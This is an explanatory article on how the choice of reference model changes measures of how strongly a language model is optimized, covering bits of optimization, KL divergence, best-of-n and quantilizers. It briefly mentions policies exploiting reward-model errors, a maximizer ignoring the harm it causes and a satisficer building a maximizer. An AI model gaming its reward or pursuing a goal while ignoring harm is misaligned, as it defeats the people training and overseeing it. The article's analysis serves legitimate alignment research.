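# How the choice of reference model changes verdicts on how strongly a language model is optimized

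## What it means to measure optimization against a reference model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of text (pretraining), then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems (post-training). People who study how AI systems pursue goals often want to know how strongly post-training has optimized a model, meaning how far it has pushed the model's outputs toward some target. Measuring this requires comparing those outputs with the outputs of a reference model, whose behavior counts as unoptimized, and the verdict depends on which reference model is used.

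Suppose a finished model reliably reaches a certain score on a task, where a score is any quantity used to rank outputs, such as a grader's points or the profit from a business plan. The base model, which has been pretrained but has had no post-training, reaches that score once in 1,024 tries. The SFT model, which has also had supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reaches it once in 8. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from halfway through the remaining training reaches it once in 2. People commonly express such odds in bits, the number of times a probability of 1 must be halved to reach them. The finished model therefore shows 10 bits of optimization against the base model, 3 bits against the SFT model and 1 bit against the checkpoint. All three figures are correct and describe the same behavior, but 10 bits sounds extreme and 1 bit sounds ordinary.

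### The stages of post-training

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sorts post-training into three kinds of optimization. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the answers in a set of example conversations, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It mostly teaches format. Lambert illustrates the need for it with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a list of executive actions and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

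Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model to earn more reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs. Lambert regards preference optimization as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in ability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the newest kind of training, uses tasks with checkable answers. A program compares a mathematical result with the known one or runs tests on code, and the model earns reward for answers that pass.

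Recipes combine these stages in different orders and amounts. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 instruction examples, then a reward model, then RLHF. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 used about a million examples, about a million preference pairs and a small RLVR run on some 10,000 prompts. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek did a large reinforcement learning run, drew answers from the resulting checkpoint, filtered them into a set of roughly 800,000, fine-tuned on those and then ran more reinforcement learning. "The SFT model" of R1 could therefore mean a model from before the main reinforcement learning run or one trained on answers from that run. Some developers now train a group of specialist models and merge their skills into one by distillation, which means training a model to match the outputs of others. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more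 than ten behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It takes some work even to state the lineage of such models, meaning the sequence of checkpoints that led to the final model.

### Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers

Reinforcement learning on language models has a simple goal on paper. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show that the whole family of policy-gradient methods, from the earliest to the ones behind today's reasoning models, maximizes one quantity:

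J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, τ for an output sampled from the model and R for that output's reward, so J is the average reward. The formula describes the training procedure but doesn't specify what kind of agent training produces. The literature describes three idealized types.

A maximizer picks the highest-scoring option. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes the standard worry that a maximizer tasked with winning money on the stock market would ignore whether it causes a crash. A satisficer accepts any option whose score is good enough, and may stop at the first one it finds. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the outputs of a reference distribution by score and samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1,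 it draws from the best tenth. This limits how much more likely any harmful output can be than it is under the reference.

Defining a maximizer or a satisficer takes only the options and their scores, but defining a quantilizer also takes a reference distribution. In the invented case above, an agent that samples from the top eighth of the SFT model's outputs produces only answers that the base model would almost never give, so its optimization looks mild relative to the SFT model and severe relative to the base model.

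### Bits of optimization and KL divergence

The count in bits comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, find the share of them that rank at least as high as the outcome achieved, and take the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. For a language model, the reference model supplies the probabilities:

bits(y) = −log₂ P( score(y′) ≥ score(y) ), with y′ drawn from the reference model

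Yudkowsky said explicitly that the number is relative to a prior measure of "the unoptimized probabilities". He also described how easily people swap one measure for another. Someone who judges a solution by human standards gives no credit for one that is obvious to humans, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. He thought this was one reason people kept reporting that AI had made no progress. The gap between 10 bits and 3 bits arises in the same way, because the SFT model already assigns high probability to much of what the base model hardly ever produces.

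A commenter under the essay objected that the bit count expresses a tail probability, like the p-value in a statistical test, and a small one is not automatically evidence of an optimizer. If any optimizer would have reached at least 100 bits, then an outcome at 10 bits is evidence *against* one, even though it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising without one. Bits measure how rare an output is under the reference model, so inferring a maximizer from them also requires knowing how many bits a maximizer would reach.

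The other measure, KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), makes no use of a score. It compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) ], with y drawn from π

Here π is the model under study (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) and π_ref is the reference. In practice, researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers from the model, subtracting the reference's log-probability for each answer from the model's, and averaging the differences. Suppose the model gives two possible replies a probability of 1/2 each, while the reference gives them 1/16 and 1/4. The model is 8 times as likely to write the first reply and twice as likely to write the second. These ratios are 3 bits and 1 bit, so the KL divergence is their average, 2 bits. (Papers often report it in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44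 bits.) The order of the two models matters because the KL divergence grows large when the model often writes things that the reference would rarely write, but is hardly affected by things that the model has stopped writing.

KL divergence reflects every kind of change, including changes of tone or layout that don't affect the score. A model that has only learned to put its answers into bulleted lists can have a high KL divergence from its reference and show no bits of optimization on a mathematics test. But if a model always reaches a score that the reference reaches with probability p, its KL divergence from that reference is at least log₂(1/p) bits, which is 10, 3 or 1 bits in the invented case.

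Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from a reference and keeps the one with the highest score, is the usual way to relate the two measures, because n shows directly how much selection took place. Papers commonly give its KL divergence from the reference as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 5.9 nats, or about 8.6 bits, for n = 1,024. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula can be wrong by an unlimited amount. For example, if every output gets the same score, keeping the best of 1,024 changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

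### Three candidate references, and why one became standard

The base model is a useful reference for measuring the total effect of post-training, because it has not had any. It also suits what Lambert calls the elicitation view, that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. However, a base model may fail to reach the score because it rambles, and the optimization measured in bits then includes learned formatting.

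The SFT model answers in the same format as the final model, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of the rewards. Comparison with an earlier checkpoint from the same run isolates the effect of a particular stretch of training. This helps developers monitor the run and study recent changes, such as a behavior that appeared in the last few hundred steps.

Among these the SFT model became the default, for reasons that had little to do with measuring optimization. Reward training in the RLHF tradition maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference:

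E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that only maximizes the reward model's output may exploit its errors. The reference is "often the SFT model". Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that it can also, less commonly, be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. The exact solution of this objective multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Developers therefore talk of a "KL budget" for moving from the SFT model to the final one, and the training logs already record how far a model has moved.

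Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, describe anchoring to the initial SFT model as the de facto standard, used for InstructGPT and Claude, and note that DPO also keeps a fixed reference. They criticize researchers for debating how to apply the penalty for diverging from the reference but seldom which reference model to use. When the reference gives a desirable answer a probability close to zero, the penalty on that answer grows without limit and outweighs any reward. In their tests with small SmolLM2 models, those that were distilled and then preference-trained, with the distilled model as reference, ended up with substantially lower reward than those that went through the two steps in the opposite order.

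Penalizing divergence from a reference model has become less customary with verifiable rewards. There is no reward model to exploit, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may therefore be unnecessary and that dropping it saves the memory needed to keep a second model loaded. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) includes the penalty in the general form of its objective but sets β to zero. In the *CARE-RFT* (2026) experiments, training without the penalty gained more on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, but training with it preserved the model's calibration and factual accuracy. The penalty has not disappeared. For example, the analysis in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (October 2026) still assumes a fixed reference such as an SFT model. Where β is zero, however, nothing in the objective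 keeps the model near the SFT model, which is a reference only in the sense that training started there.

### The Olmo 3 family

People outside the laboratories can easily mistake a company's "Instruct" model for an SFT reference, because textbooks call the SFT model "instruction-tuned". Models with "Instruct" in the title have often been through preference optimization and reinforcement learning as well, and using one of these as the reference hides most of the optimization the comparison was meant to measure.

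Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful here because the developers published a checkpoint for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and several sets of models trained from them. The Think models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The developers made the RL-Zero models, at 7 billion parameters only, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

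| Line | Checkpoints in order of training |
|---|---|
| Think | Base, Think-SFT, Think-DPO, Think (after RL) |
| Instruct | Base, Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO, Instruct (after RL) |
| RL-Zero | Base, RL-Zero |

The 32-billion-parameter models that share the Instruct name perform very differently. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, Instruct-SFT answered 8.2% of questions correctly, Instruct-DPO 23.3% and the released Instruct model 57.9%. If we ignore differences in difficulty between questions, a correct answer represents roughly 3.6 bits of optimization measured against the SFT checkpoint and 2.1 bits against the DPO checkpoint.

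The chat model in the Instruct row descends from a reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues began its supervised fine-tuning from Think-SFT because this warm start raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8 in a trial at the smaller size. The resulting model, Instruct-SFT, gave short answers without written-out reasoning. Somebody who picks "the previous checkpoint" as its reference would therefore be comparing a model that answers at once with one that reasons at length, and the KL divergence between them would largely reflect that difference.

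The Think line provides a cleaner pair of models to compare. The developers stopped reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter model after 750 steps and released the result, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. The first release is therefore an earlier checkpoint of the second. Like the family's other reinforcement learning runs, this one had no KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues call removing the penalty common practice and report that doing so did not destabilize training or cause over-optimization, in which a model gains reward while getting worse in other respects.

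RL-Zero has no SFT model in its lineage, so it lacks the conventional reference, and one must use the base model or borrow a checkpoint from another line. The base model is a difficult reference partly because its success rate depends on how one phrases the request. When Ettinger and colleagues trained from it, they found that plain prompts worked far better than the standard post-training formats. Its training also goes beyond raw text. The last part of base training includes a phase they call midtraining (unrelated to a checkpoint from the middle of a run), whose data deliberately contain instructions and written-out reasoning. During that phase, the smaller model's average on a group of mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8, before anything they count as post-training had begun.

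## How the arithmetic changes with the reference

When developers publish a checkpoint for every stage, as the Olmo 3 developers did, readers can measure the KL divergence from each checkpoint to the next, but the sum of these figures is usually higher or lower than the total divergence from the base model.

### Why KL divergences do not add up

For any single output, the final model's probability divided by the base model's equals the final model's divided by the SFT model's, times the SFT model's divided by the base model's. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, and averaging over the final model's outputs gives

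KL(final ‖ base) = KL(final ‖ SFT) + E_final[ log(SFT/base) ]

The last term resembles KL(SFT ‖ base), but it averages over what the final model writes instead of what the SFT model writes. So although KL(SFT ‖ base) is never negative, the last term is negative if the final model mostly writes things that supervised fine-tuning made less likely.

Suppose a user asks how to invest some savings, and there are only two possible replies, one cautious and one bold. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Fine-tuning on cautious examples moves the SFT model to 0.9 and 0.1, a KL divergence of 0.53 bits from the base model, and reward training then brings the final model back to 0.5 and 0.5. Relative to the SFT model, the final model is 5 times as likely to give the bold reply (2.32 bits) and 0.56 times as likely to give the cautious one (−0.85 bits), so the KL divergence is about 0.74 bits.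 The last term of the formula is −0.74 bits, so the total is zero. A researcher will therefore find a clear change with the SFT model as the reference and no change with the base model.

*Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026), a paper about pricing in financial markets, shows that the steps add up if and only if log(SFT/base) has the same average over the final model's outputs as over the SFT model's. It compares this condition with the law of cosines. KL divergence behaves like a squared length, and the squares of two sides of a triangle add up to the square of the third only if they meet at a right angle.

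A formula from Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows what determines the direction of the error. Suppose that supervised fine-tuning multiplied the base model's probabilities by exp(λr), where r is some reward and λ is the strength of the push toward it, and then rescaled them to sum to 1. Then

KL(final ‖ base) = KL(final ‖ SFT) + KL(SFT ‖ base) + λ( E_final[r] − E_SFT[r] )

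The total is larger than the sum of the steps if later training raises the average of r further, and smaller if it lowers that average. In the investment example, r is 1 for the cautious reply and 0 for the bold one, and its average falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which cancels both steps.

A long reinforcement learning run usually pursues the same reward throughout, so one would expect its steps to point in roughly the same direction and the sum of their divergences to underestimate the total. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for Gaussian distributions, two small steps with divergences ε₁ and ε₂ can produce a total of up to about ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), which is 4ε when both steps equal ε. By the same arithmetic, ten small equal steps in one direction can produce 100 times the divergence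 of a single step. If each step were 0.01 bits, the run could end 1 bit from its start, although the steps sum to only 0.1 bits. Language models don't have Gaussian distributions, but best-of-n sampling lets us do an exact calculation for them.

### Three rounds of best-of-4

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference is log n − (n−1)/n nats when no two outputs have the same score and each output is very rare. For an output y, let u be the share of the reference's outputs that score lower. Best-of-n multiplies the reference's probability of y by n·u^(n−1), because any of the n draws could be y and the other n−1 must all score lower. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n−1) log u, and the KL divergence is its average over the outputs that best-of-n selects. The average of log u over those outputs is −1/n, which gives log n − (n−1)/n. With n = 4, this is 0.64 nats, or 0.92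 bits.

Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate the best of 4 outputs from a reference, then repeats this twice more, each time sampling from the newest model and ranking by the same score. The second round picks the best of 4 outputs that are each already the best of 4, so its model matches best-of-16 from the original reference, and the third round's model matches best-of-64. The formula gives best-of-64 a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, or about 4.6 bits, from the original reference. Measuring each round against the model before it and adding up the three results gives only 2.75 bits.

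The first identity shows where the missing 1.8 bits come from. It splits the total into one term per round and averages each term over the final model's outputs instead of the outputs of that round's model.

| Round | KL from the previous model (bits) | Same step, averaged over the final model's outputs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Total | 2.75 | 4.58 |

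The first round made the best outputs almost 4 times as likely, a gain of nearly 2 bits. But the model it produced still wrote many middling outputs, whose probability had barely risen or had fallen, so the average gain over that model's outputs was 0.92 bits. The final model writes almost nothing except top outputs, so the first round's gain averaged over the final model's outputs is nearly 2 bits. This difference doesn't arise when selection has a sharp cutoff. A quantilizer that samples at random from the top quarter, applied three times, moves 2 bits in each round and exactly 6 in total.

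*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method of this kind on the general rule that M rounds of best-of-N equal one round of best-of-N^M. The method trains the model toward the best-of-N of an "anchor" model, which it periodically replaces with the current model. It keeps N small, for example 2, partly because sampling for a large N takes a lot of compute and makes training sensitive to errors in estimating how outputs rank. Because the anchor moves, someone who measured progress against it would see a series of small steps.

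The discrepancy grows with the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which treats KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done", points out that best-of-n becomes impractical for large amounts of optimization because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, would take n of around 60,000. Eight successive rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-65,536 and would reach that divergence from the original model, yet each model would be only 0.92 bits from its predecessor. OpenAI also warns that "not all nats are equal", since different training methods gain different amounts of reward from the same divergence.

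Best-of-N also makes it harder to decide which distribution to treat as the final model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps best-of-N running when the model answers users and trains the model to supply good candidates for it. The model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and more so as N grows. Judged by single samples, such a model may look weakly optimized relative to the SFT model, even though the combination of model and best-of-N that users interact with is strongly optimized.

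### Short answers, ties and saturation

For discrete outputs, the best-of-n formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence, and that bound can be far too high when individual outputs are common. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 1 and the other 0. Best-of-n misses the better output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so for large n it nearly always returns the better one. Since this at most doubles that output's probability, the KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula keeps growing with n.

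The same paper shows that the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats if every output has a distinct score and none has a probability above δ. With n = 64 and δ of one in a million, the bound is 0.008 nats. Long written answers ranked by a finely graded reward model will usually meet these conditions. Yes-or-no questions won't, and neither will pass/fail grades, which give the same score to many different answers.

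Three rounds of best-of-4 give very different results with the two-output model. The success rate rises from 50% to 93.75% in the first round and to 99.998% in the second. The KL divergence from the previous model is 0.66 bits in the first round, 0.09 in the second and about 0.00002 in the third, while the final model's divergence from the original is 1 bit. The developer applied the same selection each time, but by the third round almost every output was already a success, so selection changed very little.

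The comparison saturates when the reference already does well. If a reference reaches the top score with probability p, no model can show more than log₂(1/p) bits of optimization against it on that score. The limit is 1 bit when the reference succeeds half the time, 0.015 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds. With a reference that nearly always succeeds, the comparison shows almost no optimization even if later training has made the model much better at harder tasks, or much more persistent in pursuing the top score when something stands in its way. An earlier reference raises the limit but doesn't remove it. For example, the limit is 10 bits for the base model that succeeds once in 1,024 tries.

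KL divergence has no such limit, because models can keep changing in ways that don't raise the score. How much they change depends on the training method. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty keeps the reference's ratios between equally rewarded answers. If the reference already earns full reward on every answer, the ideal result is the reference itself. They contrast this with self-distillation, in which the model learns to match a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. In a toy task with 100 possible actions, two groups of 25 earned the reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept using both groups, whereas self-distillation collapsed onto one at every penalty strength they tried. If the reference had split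 its choices evenly between the two groups, dropping one would by itself add 1 bit of KL divergence with no gain in score.

### The reward a model appears to maximize

Changing the reference can also change what a model seems to be optimizing *for*. The reason lies in the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the solution, solve it for r and substitute the result into the objective, which makes the reference cancel out:

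E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best possible π. The result is much older than language models. Dymetman traces it through control theory and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, where the reference is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. The paper stresses the importance of the penalty, without which the optimum puts all probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie, as a maximizer would. When β is very large, the optimum is almost the same as the reference, and as β shrinks toward zero, it approaches the maximizer.

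One can also run the formula backward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + a constant for each prompt

DPO is built on this formula, but the algebra doesn't require that π came from reward training. For any model and any reference with full support (one that gives every possible output a probability above zero), the formula gives an r for which the model is exactly the optimum relative to that reference. Being the optimum for *some* reward is therefore no evidence that a model optimizes anything. As Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) put it in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, outputs with high reward become more probable "only relative to" their probability under the reference, so a different reference implies a different reward for the same model.

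In the investment example, suppose reward training had stopped earlier, and the final model gave the cautious reply with probability 0.7 and the bold one with probability 0.3. The odds of cautious to bold would be 7 to 3. The implied reward depends on how these odds compare with the reference model's.

| Reference | Reference's odds, cautious to bold | Reply the final model seems to prefer | Implied difference in reward |
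|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 to 1 | Cautious | 0.85β |
| SFT model | 9 to 1 | Bold | 1.35β |

Post-training appears to have rewarded the model for caution when the reference is the base model, but for boldness when the reference is the SFT model. These descriptions are consistent because implied rewards add up exactly along a lineage, even though KL divergences do not. Supervised fine-tuning implies a reward of 2.20β for caution, and later training subtracts 1.35β, leaving 0.85β. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) supports assigning an implied reward to supervised fine-tuning, since it proves that supervised fine-tuning learns an implicit reward of the same kind as DPO's.

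The reversal happens only when different stages of training favor different outputs. The three rounds of best-of-4 all used one score, so every reference in that lineage implies the same ranking of outputs, and only the apparent strength of optimization changes. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N is exactly the KL-penalized optimum when β is 1/(N−1) and the reward is the logarithm of an output's percentile among the reference's outputs (apart from a small correction for repeated outputs). The model after three rounds therefore has a β of 1/63 relative to the original reference, which makes it close to a maximizer, but a β of 1/3 relative to the model before it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-N also comes close to the optimum for the ordinary reward when outputs are long, assuming that the model chooses each token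 independently of the others.

Dropping the reference or averaging several of them doesn't avoid the problem. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) considers a version of DPO with no reference model, whose implied reward is β log π(y). This is equivalent to using a reference that gives all outputs the same probability, so any fluent sentence looks highly rewarded compared with random text. With several references, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy is their weighted geometric average, tilted by the reward. An equal blend of the base and SFT models above would have odds of 3 to 1. Against that blend, the final model appears to prefer the bold reply slightly, by 0.25β, which differs from the result against either model alone.

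The choice of reference also affects training. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) trained models on a signal computed from the log-ratio between a reward model and a reference, which was either the fixed SFT model or the current model that had produced the latest batch of answers. Using the current model consistently gave better results on a set of mathematics benchmarks. This shows which reference makes a better training signal, but not which one reveals what a trained model is optimized for.

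There is a reasonable case for preferring the reference used in training. If a developer penalized divergence from the SFT model and trained until the objective stopped improving, then the reward implied relative to the SFT model is the reward the developer supplied, up to a constant for each prompt. With any other reference, the implied reward only describes how the trained model differs from that reference. However, many recent runs have no KL penalty, and few train to convergence. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still consider the formula a reasonable model of such runs, since training starts at the reference and the policy typically stays close to it. On that view, the formula describes the result approximately, and its β is not a value the developer chose.

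Further observations of a model's behavior can narrow down its reward only after one has settled on a reference. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its actions, but many rewards fit the same behavior. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for agents with a standard bonus for randomness, observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant. But this result assumes that the form of the bonus is known, and the bonus plays the same role here as the reference. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing that bonus with another changes the reward recovered from the same behavior.

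For agents that act over many steps, settling on a reference may not be enough to recover the reward. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that when the environment responds partly by chance, the log-ratios between the two models no longer add up to the exact reward. Each choice also reflects how well the agent expects things to go afterward. In a predictable environment these expectations cancel from one step to the next, but chance leaves a remainder that can't be computed from the two models' probabilities. A trading agent may seem to value a risky purchase for its own sake when the log-ratio partly reflects the prices it expected next.

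## Which distribution counts as unoptimized

Bits of optimization, KL divergence and the implied reward all require a reference distribution, but none of them determines which one to use. In Yudkowsky's original proposal, *Measuring Optimization Power*, one can count the outcomes when there are finitely many, which treats them all as equally likely. For a language model, the outcomes would be strings of tokens. With a vocabulary of 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, there are 2³²⁰ possible 20-token strings. Even if a million different sentences would serve equally well, writing one of them counts as about 300 bits of optimization. Any model that writes fluent English reaches a figure of this size, so the figure doesn't help in judging post-training.

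Yudkowsky's phrase "the unoptimized probabilities" comes closer to what people want from a reference model, but pretraining also optimizes the model for accurate prediction, so one has to decide which optimization to leave out. Yudkowsky met a similar problem with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. From its programmers' point of view, every win follows from work they did once. But Deep Blue also searched for moves in each game, so one could equally credit it with new optimization every time it played. The same question arises for a model trained by reinforcement learning, whose high-scoring answers reflect the training when the reference is the base model but are normal output when the reference is the trained model.

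### What counts as a random try

A wiki entry on the forum LessWrong assigned 19.9 bits to a one-in-a-million solution, meaning one so good that it would take a million random tries to match it. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, asked what exactly counts as a random try. Armstrong also objected that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is, so an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find but only slightly better than the human one is nothing to fear.

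One commenter replied that a small gain from a great deal of search reflects the problem, because some problems leave little room for improvement. Another compared subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Both problems can be set up so that a random guess succeeds equally often. A pocket calculator then gets the same bit count as a machine that solves satisfiability problems quickly, though that machine would be vastly more powerful. So the rarity of an output under a reference is a poor guide to how sophisticated its source is.

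Later proposals replaced the random try with a default distribution, a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose a robot tidies a room, and the chance of finding the room tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048. The robot then shows 11 bits of optimization. Some critics worried that, under this definition, an observer who knew everything would count nothing as an optimizer, because nothing would surprise them. Defenders replied that the comparison is with the room as it would have been without the robot, which can be measured by setting up the same mess twice and switching the robot on for only one of them.

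This works well for robots, but in other cases the main difficulty is choosing the default. Suppose a person is playing an online game. If the default is a player who has left the keyboard, it sends no input, so pressing even one key produces an infinite KL divergence. If the default is random key presses, competent play looks highly optimized. The default could also be a player acting on habit, perhaps approximated by a simple statistical model of which key people usually press next.

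We can't compare a language model's replies with what would happen without a model, because there would be no replies to examine. We can instead compare the model with one that skipped part of its training, such as the SFT model or the base model. Skipping pretraining as well leaves a network with random weights, which writes near-random tokens. None of these references is unoptimized in general, so a statement such as "this model is strongly optimized" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies which training they mean.

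Yudkowsky proposed a check against seeing optimizers everywhere. It takes evidence to support the idea that there is an optimizer and to infer its target and strength. The idea is worthwhile only if it then predicts further observations well enough to make up for the evidence used. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by supposing that it aims for heads. The check is useful here because, for any reference with full support, there is some reward for which a given model is the optimum. A researcher could infer that reward from the model's answers to one set of prompts and test whether it predicts the answers to another. If it doesn't, the reward only restates the first set of answers.

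One participant in these online debates suggested measuring optimization by how large n must be for the best of n random draws from the reference model to look like the output. If the output beats a share u of the reference's outputs, the likelihood of n is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is greatest at n = −1/ln u. In the invented case of 10, 3 and 1 bits, an output that just reaches the score has a best-fitting n of about 1,000 against the base model, 7.5 against the SFT model and 1.4 against the checkpoint.

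The same person conceded that this leaves open where the unoptimized distribution comes from. As a partial remedy, they suggested describing a system through a series of simpler systems leading up to it, and measuring each one approximately against the outputs of the one before. The published checkpoints of a language model form such a series. The suggestion came with a warning that if system B resembles the best of N outputs from A, and C resembles the best of M outputs from B, C need not resemble the best of N × M outputs from A. The numbers do multiply for exact rounds of best-of-n on one score, but they may not when stages optimize for different scores, as when fine-tuning makes an assistant more cautious and reward training then makes it bolder.

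### The quantilizer's guarantee

In Taylor's quantilizer, the reference has a different job. It represents behavior whose harm somebody can vouch for, and whether any optimization went into it doesn't matter. Call the reference distribution D, the quantilizer Q and the unknown harm of an output c(y), which is never negative. The quantilizer drops every output below the top fraction q and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so that they sum to 1 again. (An output that straddles the cutoff keeps only part of its share.) Therefore

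Q(y) ≤ D(y) / q for every output y

Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q

On average, sampling from the top tenth is at most 10 times as harmful as sampling from the reference. For the top hundredth, the limit is 100 times, as MIRI notes in its summary of Taylor's paper. If the reference gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 replies, the top-tenth quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought of. The worst case occurs when the dangerous answers all score highly, for example because fraud is profitable.

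Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It keeps one of n draws, so the harm of its output can't exceed the total harm of all n, which on average is n times the harm of a single draw from the reference. Best-of-10 is therefore no riskier in the worst case than sampling from the top tenth.

Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. The worst case for any other strategy is that all the hidden harm lies in the output whose probability it raised most relative to the reference. If the strategy ever produces something the reference never would, the harm has no bound. A commenter under *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because keeping a model near a safe policy is now routine in RLHF.

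A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's cap on how much more likely each output can become, because KL divergence is an average over outputs. Suppose the reference produces some disastrous output with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. A model that produces it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL divergence of only 0.94 nats. A quantilizer that samples from the top 37% of the reference's outputs has a similar KL divergence, about 1 nat, but can make the disaster at most 2.7 times as likely.

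The choice of reference also determines whether a quantilizer avoids a weakness of satisficers. A satisficer may build a maximizer because doing so is a good enough way to reach its goal. If the reference distribution almost never delegates to a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do so either. This protection is lost if the reference is a checkpoint that already delegates readily.

### When the reference's own cost is unknown

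The guarantee multiplies the reference's harm, so it is only as good as our knowledge of that harm. Carey explicitly requires the average hidden cost under the reference distribution to be at most k, which makes the quantilizer's worst-case cost k/q. The reasoning is that a teacher may forget to mention a possible mistake when giving instructions, but should not make it often when demonstrating the task.

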